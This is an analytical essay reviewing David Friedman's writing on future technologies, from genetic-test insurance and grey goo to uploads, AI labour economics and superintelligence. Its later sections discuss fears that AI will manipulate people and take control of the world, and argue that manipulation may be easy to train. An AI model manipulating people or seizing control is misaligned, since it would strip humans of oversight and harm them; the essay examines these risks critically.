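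His training in price theory shows most clearly in his discussion of genetic tests. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have genes that will cost it $1,000 each and the other half have genes that will cost it $3,000 each. As long as nobody knows which half he is in, everyone can insure for $2,000. Once people can test themselves, those with good genes find $2,000 a bad deal and leave, and the price rises to $3,000. Forbidding insurers to ask for test results doesn't help, because the customers still know. Friedman's most workable remedy is for parents to buy the insurance before they conceive the child, when nobody knows which genes it will have.

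In the last chapter, "Interesting Times," Friedman (2008) warns that the technologies will not arrive one at a time. Cheap cameras might make everything people do in physical space public while encryption keeps what they do online private. Their privacy would then depend on how good virtual reality gets, since that determines how much of their lives they spend online.

He didn't think that anyone could stop all this. "There are no brakes available," he told an audience at Google, and the interesting question was "how do you adapt". Cambridge University Press reprinted the remark from a *San Francisco Chronicle* interview. His claim is plausible for the whole world over a long period, because a country that bans a technology can't stop others from developing it. But his own draft contains examples of brakes. European governments had severely restricted genetically modified crops, and he suspected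 that government control was one reason why space travel had got no further than the Moon. A twenty-year delay matters a good deal because people could use the time to prepare.

### How reviewers received it

Reviewers mostly liked Friedman's *Future Imperfect* (2008). The publisher's page includes praise from the economist Gregory Mankiw and from Lew McCreary of *Harvard Business Review*, who thought Friedman framed the possibilities even-handedly. Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, but the law professor Henry Perritt also warns in his endorsement that not everyone will agree about the size of the threats.

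In *Reason*'s "Choosing Our Own Future", the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who had written for *Extropy*, concentrated on surveillance, reproduction and ageing, and did not discuss AI. He approved of what Friedman calls libertarian eugenics, in which parents choose among the children they could have and the state does not interfere. Benford pointed out that choosing eggs and sperm before fertilisation was still impossible and would probably remain so for a generation or two. He also reported Friedman's admission that private choices can add up to a bad result for everyone, as in China, where selective abortion had helped to produce nearly 120 boys for every 100 girls by some estimates.

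After hearing Friedman speak at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, William Saletan of *Slate* asked in his column how Friedman could call the future radically uncertain and still be so sure the technologies would work. The column appears in Cambridge University Press' *David Friedman in Slate* (2008). Saletan had once written a series about scientists growing human embryos past the usual two-week limit, and three years later nobody had done it. Promising drugs kept failing because of side effects. Friedman replied that people do better on balance by encouraging biotechnology than by limiting it, which Saletan fairly described as a political answer to a question about timing.

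Friedman gives a better answer in the draft, where he writes that any of the technologies might turn out to be a "wet firecracker", but that it takes only one success to remake the world. If ten technologies each have a one-in-five chance of working, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is about 89 per cent. So he can doubt every item on his list and still be confident that the future will be strange. This doesn't justify any particular date, and Saletan was right to press him on those. But Saletan's evidence came almost entirely from biology and had little bearing on computers.

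### Nanotechnology

Friedman uses "nanotechnology" to mean building things atom by atom, as living cells do. The first step is an assembler, a machine of perhaps fewer than a billion atoms that can build other tiny machines, including copies of itself. After forty doublings, one assembler would become about a trillion. With enough of them, a person could turn a pile of dirt and some fuel into a car overnight. Nearly all the cost of the car would come from designing it, so carmakers would have the problems of software companies, including piracy. Friedman imagines a manufacturer that gives the design away and earns its money from advertisements that the driver can't switch off.

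One objection is that nature would already have made any molecular machine worth having. Friedman answers that evolution moves by small steps, each of which has to be useful. If an improvement needs twenty mutations at once and nineteen of them are no use without the twentieth, evolution will probably never find it, but an engineer might.

The same reasoning makes the technology dangerous, since engineers might also build something worse than any germ. In the "grey goo" scenario, a machine that runs on sunlight and common materials copies itself until it has consumed everything on the planet's surface. A careful designer could make it depend on an ingredient that nature doesn't supply, or limit the number of generations. The designer could also give it three copies of its instructions and have it act only when all three match, so that a cosmic ray could not cause a harmful mutation. These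 precautions would not stop someone who wants to do harm. Friedman finds some comfort in biology, where simple organisms have been copying themselves for a very long time without displacing larger ones such as blue whales. He admits that this proves little about designs that evolution could not produce.

### Uploads and artificial intelligence

If the mind is software running on the brain, a precise enough scan of a brain could be run on a computer, and the result would believe it was the person scanned. Friedman imagines a scan that leaves the original unharmed, so that there are two David Friedmans, "one running in carbon and one in silicon". He is most interested in how the law would treat them. If a program that counts as a person copies itself, somebody has to decide which one owns the house, which owes the debts and which goes to prison for earlier crimes. Switching such a program off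 might be murder, or it might be murder only if nobody ever switches it back on.

In his best puzzle, a program wants a second computer to hold a copy of itself. Friedman provides one, and in return the program agrees that the copy will work for him without pay for twelve hours a day for a year. If the law holds the copy to the agreement, it permits slavery, but if it doesn't, nobody will supply the hardware and the copy will never exist. This resembles his argument that a rule meant to protect tenants in apartment leases can leave them worse off, except that here the person the rule protects doesn't exist yet and never agreed to anything.

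Uploading is one of several routes to AI in the draft. Early researchers had tried to work out how people think and write programs that did the same, with disappointing results. Friedman pointed out that builders could make a mind without understanding one, since evolution, which has no mind, produced ours. Programmers could vary software at random, keep whatever did best on a test, and repeat the process many times. AI developers have since had their greatest success with a related method, in which they adjust a system by calculation rather than at random. They too select for results and only partly understand what they get.

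Friedman took his timing from Kurzweil, who expected computers to reach human-level intelligence in about thirty years, around 2032. Assuming that computers kept doubling in power every year or two, Friedman wrote that ten years later they would be something like a hundred times as smart as people. "We are now chimpanzees", he wrote of that point, and he added that we had better hope our new masters like us.

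The growth over ten years depends heavily on the doubling time. Power increases 32-fold if it doubles every two years and 1,024-fold if it doubles every year. Friedman's hundredfold increase requires a doubling about every eighteen months, which is within his range. By Saletan's account, he spoke at Cato in 2008 of AI a hundred times smarter than humans within thirty years, or by 2038, which is a few years earlier than in the draft.

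The weaker step is from "a hundred times as powerful" to "a hundred times as smart". A mind that runs a hundred times faster does a century's thinking in a year, which is an enormous advantage, but a chimpanzee with a century to think would still not invent algebra. Friedman remarks that a computer without software is only an expensive paperweight. The figure could also be too low. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a modest increase in hardware, with the right changes in its organisation, may produce a very large difference in ability. Although the figure of a hundred means little, his calculation gives a reason to expect machines far more capable than people soon after they draw level.

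He considered several ways people might avoid becoming like chimpanzees beside much smarter computers. They could follow Kurzweil's advice and move more and more of their own thinking into computers, until they kept the body "mainly out of sentiment". Computing power could stop growing. The mind might turn out not to be software, though he would not have bet on it. In a bracketed note to himself, he added that machines might be superintelligent but have no motives of their own. He did not develop this idea in the draft, although it bears more directly than the others on whether people would have masters.

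### Are governments the greater danger?

Friedman told the *Chronicle* that he had "three different technologies that could wipe out the species". The newspaper's examples were an engineered virus, a swarm of self-copying machines and a malevolent AI. But in a passage the Cato Institute quoted, he worried much more about "the government making the wrong response and doing damage" than about it failing to protect him.

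Friedman defends this view most fully in the nanotechnology chapter. He argues that while the technology costs billions, almost no one but governments will build weapons with it. Governments do most of the world's research on killing people, and do it in secret, where outsiders can't point out mistakes. By his account, an accident at a Soviet germ-warfare plant killed several hundred people in a nearby city. He concludes, convincingly in the case of expensive weapons, that giving governments a monopoly would leave the main danger in place and might prevent companies from selling defences against it.

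The argument is less convincing once the technology is cheap enough for a teenager to use in a basement. Friedman expects defence to win even then, because people who want to live will spend far more than people who want to kill them. He had argued similarly in *The Machinery of Freedom* that victims will outspend thieves. But a society can survive occasional thefts, while a single successful release of grey goo would destroy it. Protecting the whole planet is also a public good, like national defence, so people may spend much less on it than their lives are worth to them.

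His other main example is smallpox. After the attacks of September 2001, he learned that most of the world had no protection against the virus, that the United States had enough vaccine for only a small fraction of its people, and that an outbreak might kill hundreds of millions. He blamed centralised control, saying the authorities had decided the problem was solved and kept too little capacity to reverse that decision. This was a serious failure, but governments had also organised the campaign that eradicated the disease. It is hard to see who in a free market would have bought vaccinations against an extinct disease, or paid to keep a reserve for everyone else.

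Friedman acknowledges that a technology a talented teenager could use to end the world makes the case for central regulation "look a lot better" than usual. He writes that this case persuaded Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, even though Drexler normally preferred markets. Friedman does not say that he was persuaded himself. His chapter on AI proposes no government policy, and his strongest argument against regulation does not carry over easily to AI, since private companies, not weapons laboratories, have built the most capable AI systems.

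## What has he contributed as a speaker, blogger and commenter, and what does he say about AI now?

Friedman now writes about AI on his blog, among dozens of other subjects. He was arguing with strangers online long before he had a blog. In the comments on Alexander's review of *The Machinery of Freedom*, a reader reminded him of their debate almost twenty years earlier on soc.history.what-if, an early internet discussion group for alternative history.

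At the end of 2005, *New Blog By David Friedman*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, recommended Friedman's new blog, *Ideas*. The writer had once taught a student seminar on libertarianism using *The Machinery of Freedom*. He thought highly of every *Ideas* post he had read but would not single any out, because Friedman's positions were provocative and he did not want to start a debate about them on his own site.

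Friedman later moved to Substack, a newsletter platform. In *What you will find here*, he tells new subscribers that he cannot predict what he will write about and refers them to "eighteen years of blog posts" for a sample, which dates the move to about 2023. The index *Sitemap* (2025) lists more than sixty posts from that year. Three are on tariffs, several are on money, and others cover Ukraine, fertility decline, drones, hell and how to rear children who will like you. Judging by their titles, at most two are about AI. In January 2026 he posted a dozen times, on subjects including immigration, George Orwell's mistakes and his favourite poets, and none of the titles mentions AI.

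### Talking to libertarians, and to critics

Friedman also uses the blog to arrange talks. In 2025 he posted "Anyone want a talk in Europe?" and followed it with "My European Speaking Trip" and "My Speaking Trip". He also wrote a post about Porcfest, an annual libertarian festival in New Hampshire. A list of recordings on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing In It includes a debate with Walter Block on Austrian and Chicago economics, a discussion of Donald Trump's tariffs for the Institute of Economic Affairs (a free-market think tank in London), and several talks on climate change.

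Friedman has criticized other libertarians' arguments since at least 1989, when he argued that a principle of absolute property rights would forbid people to switch on a flashlight. One of his recordings is called "Arguments Libertarians shouldn't make", and one of his 2025 posts is "How to Argue for Libertarianism".

He also answers critics, sometimes very late. In *My Response to David Osterfeld*, Friedman replies to a writer who had criticised his anarchism, and adds that he learned only afterwards that Osterfeld had died in 1993. In 2013 he responded to a nine-year-old piece in which the economist Brad DeLong argued that the seventeenth-century Scottish Highlands showed how badly a stateless society works. Friedman posted his response on DeLong's blog and noticed the piece's age only after waiting for the response to appear.

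### Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten

Friedman and Scott Alexander had disagreed in public before Alexander reviewed the book, and they stayed on good terms. Friedman wrote a reply to Alexander's FAQ against libertarianism. The blogger at Cognitive Strain enjoyed the reply and thought both men extremely smart, but considered Alexander the well-informed layman of the two. David Henderson mentioned in a 2015 Econlib post that Friedman had raved about Alexander.

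On 2 March 2015, readers of Slate Star Codex met at Friedman's house in San Jose. The blog's announcement, *California Meetups (Rererevised)*, invited everyone, including people who seldom read the blog. Alexander published his review later that month and declared the visit as a conflict of interest. Friedman kept hosting meetups after Alexander replaced the blog with Astral Codex Ten. He has advertised spring and autumn gatherings on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, in notices such as *South Bay Meetup 12/9*. In one, he says that children are welcome and that anyone still there at dinner time will get dinner. Friedman also recommends Astral Codex Ten on his Substack.

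The discussion under the 2015 review shows how he argues. One commenter doubted that tribes were really anarchies, since a chief or council rules a tribe much as a dictator or an oligarchy rules a city. Friedman replied that many such societies never had the central authority the commenter was assuming. Among the Comanche, a war chief was simply a man who proposed a raid and persuaded others to join. They obeyed him during the raid but could leave whenever they liked. Friedman also cited medieval Iceland and the traditional institutions of Somaliland, and linked to a draft of *Legal Systems Very Different from Ours* so that people could check the details. The reader who remembered the old debate then countered with sixteenth-century Poland, where private enforcement had worked badly.

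Friedman was right on the point in dispute, because one society without chiefs refutes the claim that tribes always have them. But another commenter in the same thread suggested that anarchy survives only where people are too poor or too mobile to be worth conquering, and the Comanche fit this description rather well. Iceland's farmers were settled, but they were poor and lived across an ocean from the nearest king. His examples therefore do little to show that a rich, settled country could manage without a state.

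He did the same on LessWrong, where he recommended the finished book to someone who wanted real examples of law enforcement without government police. His most useful contribution to these forums is probably his knowledge of the ethnography, which can improve discussions that would otherwise rely on intuition.

### Job losses and Ricardo's horses

In *How Can AI Make Us Worse Off?*, Friedman (2025) takes it as obvious that AI can make people better off and asks how it might make them worse off, beginning with unemployment. In a little over a century, farming fell from about half of the labour force to just over 1 per cent, with no apparent effect on overall employment. He expects AI to eliminate particular jobs, such as driving trucks and cabs, in the same way. If the change takes a decade instead of a century, many of those workers will be substantially worse off. He says consumers will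 gain more than the workers lose, but grants that this may be little consolation to the workers.

As AI takes over more kinds of work, fewer existing jobs remain for people to move into, but goods become cheaper. Friedman points out that a job at half the pay is no problem if everything costs a quarter of what it did, since the worker can then buy twice as much. His example assumes that every price falls that far. If a worker spends a third of her budget on rent, which does not fall, and everything else she buys drops to a quarter of its old price, her old standard of living costs half of what it used to, and at half pay she only breaks even.

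He is more worried about who receives the income. When a self-driving truck replaces a driver, capital replaces the driver's labour and skill. This raises the return on capital and lowers the return on labour, so people who own wealth or are willing to save gain, and people with only their labour to sell lose.

Friedman takes this argument from David Ricardo, who made it two centuries ago in a chapter on machinery. Ricardo added the chapter to a later edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to correct what he had come to regard as his own error. He imagined a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them would produce more if he fed it to horses. Switching to horses can hurt the men. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each man eats one unit of food a year and the farm produces 110 units, so the farmer keeps 10. He replaces fifty men with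 horses that eat the same fifty units, and output rises to 115 after he has paid interest on the cost of the horses. He now keeps 15. The farm is more productive, but fifty men have lost fifty units of food, and the farmer has only five more to hire any of them back with.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect where people invest new savings, without pulling capital out of existing jobs. Friedman quotes this qualification, but it is less reassuring in his own scenario because he thinks the change may be unusually fast.

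He also thinks AI may lower the wages of skilled workers relative to unskilled workers, because it replaces human skill in particular. Skilled workers earn more to begin with, so pay would become more equal even as labour as a whole earned less relative to capital.

A fall in labour's share of national income would fit this argument, but it would not prove that AI was the cause. Alexander remarked in his review that capital's share began a steady climb around 1973, decades before the first LLM. Friedman had written in that year's first edition that the share had not consistently increased, which was true at the time. Measuring employees' pay against gross domestic income adds another problem, because that total includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it wears out. A boom in data centres, whose chips soon need replacing, could therefore lower the employees' share without making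 any owner richer. Employees' total pay can also rise while their share falls. If the economy grows by 4 per cent and their share slips from 50 to 49.5 per cent, their pay still rises by about 3 per cent. To find out whether AI is doing anything like what happened to Ricardo's labourers, who lost their food, economists would have to compare industries that adopted it heavily with industries that did not, and follow what workers in each can buy.

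### When machines do everything

Friedman then considers the extreme case, in which robots can and do perform all human work, though he does not expect this any time soon. Production would need only capital, raw materials and land, and all income would come from owning them, "possibly redistributed via political mechanisms". In a less extreme version, people would still pay one another for a few things, perhaps child rearing and back rubs.

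Friedman rightly rejects the argument that nobody could end up worse off than today because people who disliked the new economy could go back to making things the old way. Old-fashioned farming needs land, tools and materials, and the farmers would have to outbid the machines' owners for them. People could drop out together if they already owned everything they needed, but not if they owned only their labour.

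This is the best argument in the post, but it undermines his earlier claim that goods would be very cheap in such a world because, if they were not, humans could still compete in making them. That claim holds only for goods that need little land or material. If machine owners wanted farmland for solar panels and bid its rent up tenfold, bread could become expensive, and unemployed people could not undercut the price by growing wheat, since they would have to pay the same rent.

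The reference to redistribution is also awkward for an anarcho-capitalist. Without a state to tax the owners, someone with no land, capital or saleable labour could not buy law or protection. He would depend on charity, even to protect what charity had given him. Friedman does not consider in the post how a stateless society would handle this.

### The gerbil problem

So far Friedman has treated AI as a tool that people own, but he also considers the possibility that it might have aims of its own. He quotes his forecast in *Future Imperfect* that people would be chimpanzees, "perhaps gerbils", beside much smarter computers and "had better hope that our new masters like pets". In 2008 he thought this was a problem for his children or grandchildren, but ChatGPT made it more urgent. Some people fear that AI will manipulate humans, take control of the world and perhaps destroy the species. Friedman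 describes them as reasonable but is "not entirely sold" on their scenario.

Friedman expects LLMs to get faster as computers do, but thinks it unclear whether they will get smarter, partly because of how they learn. Developers built them by analysing an enormous body of human writing and working out how a human would respond to a given text, and no comparable body of superhuman writing exists. He would find superhuman AI plausible if engineers instead began with a software copy of a human brain and ran it on a much faster machine with far more memory.

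This describes only the first stage of training, and developers were already adding another when he wrote. They give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result, a program that has to pass a set of tests, or a formal proof. The model makes many attempts, the computer marks those that succeed, and the developers adjust the model so that it produces more like them. Developers therefore need a way to recognise a superhuman answer but don't have to write one in advance, and recognising a correct proof is far easier than finding it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind described in 2017, had already reached superhuman strength without studying human games. It learned by playing against itself, and then beat the version that had defeated a world champion.

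Friedman had described much the same method in his 2002 draft, where he suggested that programmers could evolve an AI. That process needs a test but doesn't need a library.

Friedman said only that it was "not clear" that LLMs would get smarter, so he made no forecast that could turn out wrong. But his reason for doubting it was bad, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check.

A narrower version of his argument may hold for work that nobody can check easily. Developers have no quick test of whether a foreign policy or a business strategy was wise, so training has to rely on human examples and judgement.

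Even there the limit is loose, because people can often recognise a better plan than any they could have devised. It also offers little protection against the danger Friedman describes, which is AIs smart enough to manipulate people. Whether a message persuaded its reader is fairly easy to record, so manipulation may be one of the easier skills to train.

### Does a machine need a will of its own?

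Friedman's other reason for doubt is that he does not understand how humans come to have consciousness, purpose and will, so he does not know whether advanced software would be a person with its own purposes or only a very advanced tool. Nobody else understands consciousness either, but his own economics suggests an easier way to think about purpose. In price theory he infers what people want from what they do, as in his joke about the Porsche. By the same standard, if a program reliably overcomes obstacles to reach some result, that result is its objective, whether or not the program feels anything. Such a program could be dangerous even if it is not a person.

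He ends with Ray Kurzweil's proposal that people should become partly computers themselves, again quoting *Future Imperfect*. He asks the reader to imagine finding it obvious that 89,352 times 40,327 is 3,603,298,104. Multiplying large numbers is not much use, but he argues that anyone who can build a machine as intelligent as a person, by designing it, evolving it or copying the brain, should also know enough to move more valuable parts of human thinking into hardware.

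Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, so it does not belong on that list. LLM developers learned to train a machine on text and test results, which is of little help to a surgeon trying to connect a machine to a brain. People may therefore have to live alongside much smarter machines for a long time before they can merge with them.
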